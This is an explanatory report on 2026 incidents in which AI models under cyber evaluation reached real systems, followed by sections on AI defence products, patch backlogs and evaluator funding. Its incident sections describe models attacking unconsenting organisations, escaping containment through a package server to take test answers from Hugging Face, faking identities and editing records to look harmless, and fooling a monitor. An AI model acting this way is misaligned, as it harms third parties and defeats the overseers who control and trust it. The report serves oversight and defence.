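In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had mostly described the real systems as part of a simulation. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation. It now believes that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless in pursuing their task.

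The best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which reran the model from particular points in its record and changed what it could see. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single outputs from the run, without their context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system.

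In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. It assumed that a company with the right name must be within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

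These results count against Irregular's view that the attacks on the matching domain revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Irregular has a point about skill, since the techniques were basic. But Anthropic's models differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real, which a developer would want to know before release. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

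### How rare were the incidents?

In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, about one in 23,500. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two figures are compatible, but their denominators differ. Anthropic counted runs of its own models in cyber evaluations where it believed the models could have reached the internet. Irregular counted advanced simulations, presumably across all its customers, and does not say how many there were. If there were a million, its figure would allow for almost 100 incidents.

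Adding the January run to Anthropic's six and dividing by 141,006 would also be wrong. That total doesn't include the January run, which Anthropic found among records that the first review had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A large number of undiscovered attacks is therefore unlikely, but Claude could have missed some. In a separate test, the reasoning in the Mythos 5 record led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

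A more useful rate would cover only the runs in which the internet was open and the model couldn't reach its intended target. Neither company has published that rate, which could be much higher. Even at one in 23,500, an evaluator that ran 5,000 independent simulations before each release would have about a 19% chance each time of at least one attack on a real organisation.

### Why did nobody notice?

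Responsibility for containment was split between Anthropic, which wrote the prompt ruling out internet access, and Irregular, which supplied an environment that had it. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither has said whose job it was to test the connection before a run, though Anthropic accepts that both could have checked more carefully.

The prompt also made the mistake more dangerous because it didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. A model that trusted the prompt had reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope.

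Irregular's logs were hard to monitor because the models had permission to hack. Ordinary security software raises an alarm at an attempted break-in, but nearly every run in a cyber evaluation contains one. A real attack may differ from a permitted one only in its target. Irregular also says the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

That explains why reviewers might miss an attack in the logs, but monitoring the network would have been an easier way to find the fault. In a test meant to have no internet access, any outside connection is an error, whatever the model is trying to do, so a monitor could have raised an alarm without judging whether an attack was legitimate.

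Short deadlines probably contributed. Irregular usually delivers its results within 48 to 72 hours, and the affected Anthropic runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left reviewers little time. The deadlines don't explain why the fault persisted from January until July, since Irregular and Anthropic could have reviewed the older logs at any point.

Because four developers relied on the same supplier, one fault affected all of them. Anthropic values outside partners partly because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone. That variety is less useful if every developer's tests depend on the same faulty infrastructure. When Irregular paused the affected evaluations, it interrupted work for several customers at once.

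Anthropic and OpenAI shared a supplier, Irregular, which alerted OpenAI two days after Anthropic alerted it to the problem. OpenAI might otherwise not have found the problem for months. But the public had to wait for each customer to make a statement. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later explained that it had timed its own account to follow its customers' statements.

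SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that an evaluator who discovers a configuration error months later should be able to tell each customer which of their runs it affected. This remedy would suit any buyer of these tests. It would require the evaluator to record the exact configuration of every run.

### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI's cyber tests routinely gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so its failure involved no misunderstanding about access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

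In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

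Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

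About 8% of runs were affected, a far higher proportion than in Anthropic's review, but that figure comes from one difficult test with the internet open throughout. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. Agents sometimes misbehaved without that error, so it can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, or that they must not deceive people.

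The AI Security Institute (AISI) had some warning that its test environments were imperfect. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its research activity. This leak was much less serious than an attack, but it showed that an agent could learn a lot about the world outside its sandbox.

AISI discovered the July incident much faster than Irregular discovered its own. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The activity had gone unnoticed for three days because nothing was monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

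### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's failure came during an internal evaluation with no outside evaluator. OpenAI (2026) was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can build working exploits. The environment had no direct internet access, and the models' only indirect access was through an internal server that fetched and stored software packages for them to install.

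The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to escape the test environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, broke into its production systems using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and obtained solutions from its database. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media.

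OpenAI concluded that the models had been fixated on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for that narrow goal, attacking another company to do better on the test.

| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in the test | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked, except for software packages |
| How models reached real systems | Used the open connection | Used the permitted connection | Broke through the package server |
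| First detection | Anthropic's review of old records | AISI's network monitoring | Security teams at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Most direct repair | Check and close the connection | Restrict what agents can reach | Strengthen and monitor every layer of isolation |

The Hugging Face case is the most worrying for containment, because the models got past a barrier that OpenAI had deliberately built. A careful check of the settings would have prevented the Irregular incidents but probably not this one, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaw.

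### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model tested without internet access may appear less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. A developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Johnson (2026) reported this defence on 17 August in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

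Ten days earlier, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular's later argument doesn't really address that criticism, because the incidents happened in tests that its customers believed were offline, so nobody had weighed the benefit of a realistic test against the danger of an open connection.

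The argument is stronger when applied to future tests. An evaluator that never allows internet access may underestimate the most capable models, the ones developers most need to understand. But it could measure how much access matters by running the same tasks with a restricted connection and with none, then allow the connection only where it changes the result.

A restricted connection typically uses an allowlist, which lets a model reach a few named outside addresses and blocks the rest. In October 2026 three US agencies recommended a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for all traffic, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This would have stopped most of what AISI's agents did, provided that the list excluded sites where they could post or send messages. The method has limits, however. In the Hugging Face attack, the server that let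 approved packages in also gave the models a way out.

Evaluators therefore need several layers of protection. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Andrew Schoka, who runs the security company Hardshell, said testers should consistently overestimate what a model can do. Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan, which also attacks models before release, doubts that existing best practices are enough, even for a tester that follows all of them. Australia's official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials and shutdown procedures that staff have tested.

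### The repairs

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review and has set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with the customer and recheck invented names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off all internet access until it has a new containment process.

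Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Its post-mortem gives no technical explanation of why the connection was open, so other evaluators can learn only general lessons from it.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed by 31 August. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company now uses a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though it already knew about those cases when it tested the monitors on them. It has set requirements for partners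 that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for longer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. AISI then resumed most of its work. OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests, including who agrees to internet access and when a test must stop.

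### Who might be liable?

The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to any of these tests. In the Irregular cases, they could plausibly blame the evaluator for leaving the connection open, or the developer for supplying a model without its usual safeguards and giving it false information. Anthropic is treating the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this approach to reviewing mistakes does not settle who would pay damages. The contract between the two companies might divide the cost, but it would not normally stop an injured third party from suing either.

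A criminal case would be harder, because computer misuse offences generally require a person to have known or intended that the access was unauthorised, and the staff involved apparently believed the models were attacking a simulation. A negligence claim would depend more on whether the companies should have foreseen the danger. Before July 2026, they could argue that such attacks were unexpected, but an evaluator that repeats the mistake now would find that much harder.

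Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether police had contacted them, and none responded. A group of Republican state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that they are at least considering an investigation. In October a US government task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). But a developer can report only what it knows, and in the Irregular cases the evaluator held some of the relevant logs.

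## What do AI-powered cyber defence products do, and how well do they work?

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face partly by exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about. Defenders can use the same skill to find such flaws before attackers do. Finding and repairing flaws is one of four jobs that AI-powered defence products do.

Repair products read source code, look for flaws and propose fixes. OpenAI's Codex Security and Google's CodeMender work this way.

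Attack products, such as Armadin's swarm of agents, try to break into a customer's network with the customer's permission. A repair product might find a flaw in a program, while an attack product might find that an administrator left a password where an intruder could read it.

Detection and response products look for intruders and help to remove them. OpenAI says Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, covers investigating threats, improving detection and supporting the response. In Anthropic's similar programme, Project Glasswing, selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model helped a bank in the programme to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

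Agent monitors, such as Apollo's Watcher, watch an organisation's own AI agents and flag or block unauthorised actions. Investors are especially interested in this kind of product. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most of the AI security companies that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2026 were building ways to secure agents.

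The market is growing quickly, but funding and adoption don't show that the products work. Reuters reports that Armadin has raised $445 million in total. Corma, which trains its own models for security teams, reached a $1 billion valuation three months after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Corma Raises $125 Million to Scale AI Cybersecurity* (2026). Corma says leading companies were already using its technology when a wave of serious flaws became public in October.

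Repair is the easiest of the four jobs to measure, because people can count flaws and fixes. They can't count the intrusions that a product prevented. If a monitor rarely raises an alarm, the agents it watches may be behaving well, or it may be missing their bad behaviour.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

A repair product starts by scanning the code and building a threat model. It then forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw. For example, the program might accept a sender's stated message length without checking it, and a false length could make the program overwrite its own memory. The product checks whether an outsider's input can reach that part of the code.

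Next the product tries to confirm the suspected flaw by triggering it. A flaw it can trigger is unlikely to be a false alarm. Codex Security does this in an isolated environment, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. The isolation matters for the same reason as in an evaluation.

The product then writes a patch and checks that it blocks the original attack. It also runs regression tests, which check that everything that used to work still does. Patching can be harder than finding the flaw, because other people's software may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes.

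A person then reviews the result. In Codex Security, the customer decides which findings to investigate and which changes to apply. Flaws in someone else's software take more work. For many of its findings, Anthropic has one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. Someone must also check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the people who maintain the software.

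The report goes to the maintainers privately. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

Finally, everyone who runs the software must install the patch, which can take several steps. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that to fix PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, an administrator had to replace the software and then stop and restart the web server, because otherwise the old code stayed in memory. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Users who don't install the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

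### What the products have found and fixed

The best-controlled baseline is the August 2025 final of the two-year AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Working without human help, seven automated systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

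DARPA had planted the flaws, so it knew how many the systems missed, which nobody knows about a search of ordinary code. However, the contest's organisers, rather than software maintainers, judged the patches. A maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test because it makes the code harder to work on.

Google's published results from the same year are smaller but concern real software. In August 2025 it announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its flaw-hunting agent. A month earlier it had said that Big Sleep used intelligence about attackers' plans to find a flaw in the SQLite database that criminals were about to exploit. If Google is right, this prevented an attack, which is a much better result than finding a flaw that no one was about to exploit. In October 2025 Google said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that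 people had reviewed each one.

The programmes of 2026 are far larger, and their figures come almost entirely from the companies that run them.

| Programme | Found | Checked | Fixed | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | 54 planted flaws | Against the organisers' list | 43 | DARPA, the organiser |
| CodeMender, six months to October 2025 | Not given | People reviewed every patch | 72 | Google's own |
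| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70,000 marked by people; over 500,000 judged fixed automatically | OpenAI's own |
| Glasswing partners, first month | Over 10,000 rated high or critical | Not given | Not given | Anthropic's own |
| Anthropic's scan of open-source software, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,376, of which 94.2% were valid | 629 | Anthropic's own |

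OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the Codex Security totals, which cover more than 30,000 codebases. They are hard to interpret without the number of findings or the share that were false. The larger total relies on software to detect that a flaw is gone, and neither total separates trivial flaws from dangerous ones.

Some results from single organisations are more informative. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought Mythos Preview had a better false-positive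 rate than human testers. Both accounts reach the public through Anthropic, but Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate how many flaws its browser had.

### Can outsiders check the Glasswing figures?

Anthropic (2026) publishes more detail about its open-source work than a press release would. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so others can later check that it hasn't altered the details. This openness has let outsiders find problems.

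Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with Anthropic's ledger nearly five months into the Glasswing project. The dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, while the ledger listed 202. The ledger also included 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity therefore doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were valid. His employer, VulnCheck, sells competing vulnerability information, but anyone could repeat his count.

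The high validity rate and the withdrawals may both be accurate. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it because an attacker can't reach the code. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November to maintainers without the outside check. The 94.2% rate applies only to the findings that the security firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious for review, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

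Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. Among findings where Garrity could compare Claude's rating with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings in their early reviews, agreeing with 62.4% of the 1,752 high or critical ratings from Mythos Preview.

In May, security writer Bruce Schneier denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is sensible because they would help attackers, but Anthropic could publish the false-positive rate for unvetted reports and the cost of each confirmed flaw without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic's launch price for the model, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million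 written, is a poor guide to the cost of a fix.

### The patching bottleneck

Suppose an AI tool finds 200 valid flaws in a company's software each week and the company's engineers can fix 50. The backlog grows by 150 a week and reaches 1,500 after ten weeks. If the engineers fix flaws in the order they were found, a flaw found in week ten waits another 30 weeks. If the tool found twice as many flaws, the engineers would still fix 50 a week, and the backlog would grow by 350 a week.

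Anthropic's open-source work has followed a similar course. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

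Some of those findings will turn out to be false, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But the backlog is larger than these totals suggest. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Anthropic blames limited capacity for much of the delay.

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. They had patched 75 of the 530 flaws by then, so the average presumably reflects the quick repairs and will rise as they finish the slow ones.

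The maintainers who receive vulnerability reports describe the same problem. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five reports from Mythos, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages alongside a full-time job, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that his employer had seen a sharp rise in reports this year, few of them serious.

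Elizabeth Barron is the only full-time employee of the PHP Foundation, which also has 14 mostly part-time contractors. She said AI had made programmers more efficient, but the project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed changes as a year earlier, and people still had to review them (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times).

AI developers have begun to pay for this work. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches, so even a well-staffed effort found flaws faster than it fixed them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model through Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source groups, according to the Linux Foundation's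 *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Credits can help with patching as well as finding flaws, but they don't pay volunteers to review the patches.

Organisations fix flaws much faster when they own the code and employ people to repair it. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed all 271 that it found. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. However, the bottleneck then moves to Microsoft's customers, who must test and install the updates. The October update broke a Windows security setting on some machines, which gives administrators a reason to wait before installing updates.

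### Does the whole backlog matter?

Attackers use very few of the flaws that people find. Microsoft had published more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by late October, while the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws, well under 1% as many, to its list of those under attack that year, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If a company with 200 new flaws a week knew which two attackers would use, its engineers could fix those first and the backlog would hardly matter.

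Nobody knows in advance, and severity ratings are a weak guide. If Claude rated the 200 flaws as it did those in Garrity's comparison, it would mark 183 as high or critical, and the maintainers would mark about 103. Either list has at least twice as many flaws as the engineers can fix.

The US list also reflects only past attacks that defenders noticed. Writing a working attack used to take scarce skill, so attackers concentrated on the most rewarding flaws. If models make writing attacks easy, flaws that defenders could once safely leave unfixed for months may need fixing sooner.

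### The flaws of October 2026

PHP had such a flaw. Its developers had known since 2024 that it could leave half-finished data behind when it ran out of memory, but didn't see how an attacker could use this. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working in Patch the Planet with GPT-5.6 Sol, built an attack that could take over a server without a password. They reported it on 11 August. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found a flaw eight days later, according to the timelines in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and says one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months.

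The two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation released patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's first report. OpenAI attributed the delay to the difficulty of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026). The maintainers also changed their minds several times about how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions (Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026).

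The flaws did not stay secret until the planned date. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and does not know how the attacker learned of them. Then a security firm accidentally published details early, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Surý said the original schedule was no longer safe because people had started using AI to look for the flaws as soon as they heard about them.

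PHP2Shell was one of several serious problems that became public within about a week, which some people online called "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up on them. Hacktron is a security company, but its account draws on advisories and other firms' reports.

| Problem | Remedy available | Known attacks by early November | What held up the defence |
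|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts; 24 firewalls taken over | A slow repair and many outdated installations |
| Brotli, software that unpacks compressed data | 21 October | On the US list of exploited flaws; few details public | Copies hidden inside other software |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency | Owners had not installed the fix |
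| GitLab, a platform for developing software (earlier flaw) | 12 October | Attempts, including one on Alpine Linux | At Alpine, two updates that did not close the hole |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | Browsers blocked the keys on 17 October | None confirmed | Software other than browsers may still trust the keys |

The fix for Plex had been available for more than two months when attacks began, about a day after a researcher published an account of the flaws. Automatic updates would have protected the owners who were attacked, but finding the flaws faster would not have.

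The PHP patches also spread slowly. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Surý produced unofficial patches for some of those versions. Wiz saw the number of exposed machines fall by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. Some organisations could not tell whether they were affected, because PHP runs inside products such as firewalls. A week after the release, the Dutch cyber security agency was still investigating 354 products.

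The damage was smaller than many people had feared, partly because of defenders' precautions. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted break-ins but only a handful of confirmed ones, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. Cloudflare had switched on protection for its customers about nine hours before the announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, and many organisations took their services offline. The precautions also interrupted 32 British government services.

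But attackers also found the flaws hard to use. An attack built for one server rarely works on the next without adjustment. In Hacktron's tests, the best commercial AI models made that adjustment in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. If open-weight models become able to do this, the next flaw of this kind could do far more harm before most people have patched it.

### A head start for defenders

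Developers try to give defenders the most capable models before attackers can get them. When tests show that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer restricts its release and lets selected defenders use it first. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls this period of early access "the defender's window" in *The Defender's Window*.

Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI has two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it to vetted Daybreak participants first. The Red level includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for finding unknown flaws and testing attacks. In OpenAI's tests, this model answered 95% of requests for advanced cyber work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2%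 for the version in Daybreak Blue, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders without Red access will therefore get little help proving that a flaw is real. Red access also carries a risk, because a criminal who stole a login would get a great deal of help from the model.

The case for giving defenders a head start is strong when they control the whole process of finding a flaw, fixing it and sending the new version to users. Mozilla could do all of this before the public had access to Mythos Preview. Large technology companies are in a similar position, and so many people use their software that securing it protects much of the internet.

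The window before other companies have equally capable models looks too short for everyone else. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported. PHP took 71 days just to produce a patch, with help from OpenAI, Google and several security firms, and many users had still not installed it a week later. Rivals are also catching up. OpenAI soon did so with GPT-5.5 on the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, and Anthropic warned in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as its own. Customers want access too. OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised for the staggered release of Astra and promised to widen access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

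PHP2Shell raises another doubt, because restricting the newest model doesn't protect anyone from attacks that use older ones. Calif's Ryan Austin says he used no special models and no tools that other people couldn't get. He was in OpenAI's programme, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have refused an outsider more often. But a skilled person could find the flaw with a model that was already on sale, and Wiz also found it, so a criminal group could have found it too.

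Attackers have AI too, so if defenders had left the PHP flaw alone, an attacker would probably have found it first, with no patch in preparation and no warning to Cloudflare. Tom's Hardware notes that the flaw might have stayed harmless if AI had never made it exploitable, but that would be a good argument against looking for it only if defenders alone had AI.

A longer head start would help defenders, but they would need less of one if flaws were closed faster. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The November figures suggest that this shift is far from complete. Paying maintainers, updating software automatically and retiring old versions would all shorten the time between finding a flaw and closing it.

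### Does better defence lower catastrophic risk?

There is a plausible argument that it does. A fix in a shared component protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes some in the Linux kernel, the FreeBSD operating system and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Each fix removes a possible route into hospitals, power companies and online shops. Old code also contains a limited number of easy-to-find flaws. If defenders remove most of them, attacks will take more time and money.

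The published results count flaws and patches, and with the possible exception of Big Sleep's SQLite case, they don't show that a product stopped an attack. An attacker needs only one way in, so fixing 90 of a network's 100 usable flaws may slow an intruder without keeping them out. The remaining flaws are also likely to be in the most vulnerable organisations, since those that patch last tend to run old software with few staff. A better test would compare successful intrusions over a year at hospitals or utilities that use the product with those at similar organisations that don't.

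Many intrusions don't depend on a software flaw. Some use stolen passwords or deceive an employee. In October attackers compromised the release system of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to AI models, and published a malicious version, according to Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*. The eMudhra problem came from badly generated secret keys, one of which was the number 4. Attack products and intrusion detection may catch some of these, and basic measures such as a second login step help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

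Cyber defence can reduce the risk of a large-scale cyberattack, though nobody has measured by how much. It does almost nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Better security could stop someone from stealing an unguarded model for that purpose, but it can't stop a person who gets the same help through an ordinary account or from an open-weight model.

These products offer only partial protection against loss of control. A repair product might have found the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their test in July, and agent monitors could notice a model doing something nobody asked for. However, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Patches also can't stop an agent from misusing access its owner deliberately gave it, because this doesn't require a software flaw.

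## Who pays and owns the evaluators, and does it bias their findings?

Most outside evaluators depend on the developers they test for money, computing power or access to models. The most direct form of this dependence is auditee-pays, in which the organisation being examined chooses and pays its examiner. Company auditors and credit-rating agencies usually work this way. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that competition for such contracts can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, and that auditors may favour a client unconsciously.

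An evaluator that charges nothing may still have conflicts of interest that a rule about fees would not cover. Its investors may own shares in the developer, its staff may have worked there, or its founders may hope the developer will buy the company.

| Evaluator | Main known source of money | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free tokens and access to unreleased models |
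| Irregular | Fees from developers; venture capital | Shares an investor, Sequoia Capital, with OpenAI; may soon share a second |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Fees, including from Anthropic for evaluation | Runs a joint business group with Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Venture capital; sales to developers | Anthropic has invested in it; OpenAI considered buying it |
| FAR.AI | Caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of revenue | Consults for developers |
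| AISI | British government, about £66 million a year | Needs developers' consent to test unreleased models |

### Fees

Irregular depends on developers for its core business. Its customers include the four developers whose models escaped from its test environment, yet its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the bad publicity had not harmed the company. Developers decide whether to hire Irregular again, so a loss of public trust hurts the company only if developers also care about that loss.

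Accenture's arrangement is much larger. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

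On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to violate the condition on other business. The reported conditions would still let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee.

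Developers also pay for the tests themselves. Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that in 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside groups to build new benchmarks, including tens of thousands of questions. Good tests were scarce, so the money was useful. But a developer that picks which proposals to fund also influences which dangers get measured, even if everyone scores the results honestly.

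### Shared investors and staff shares

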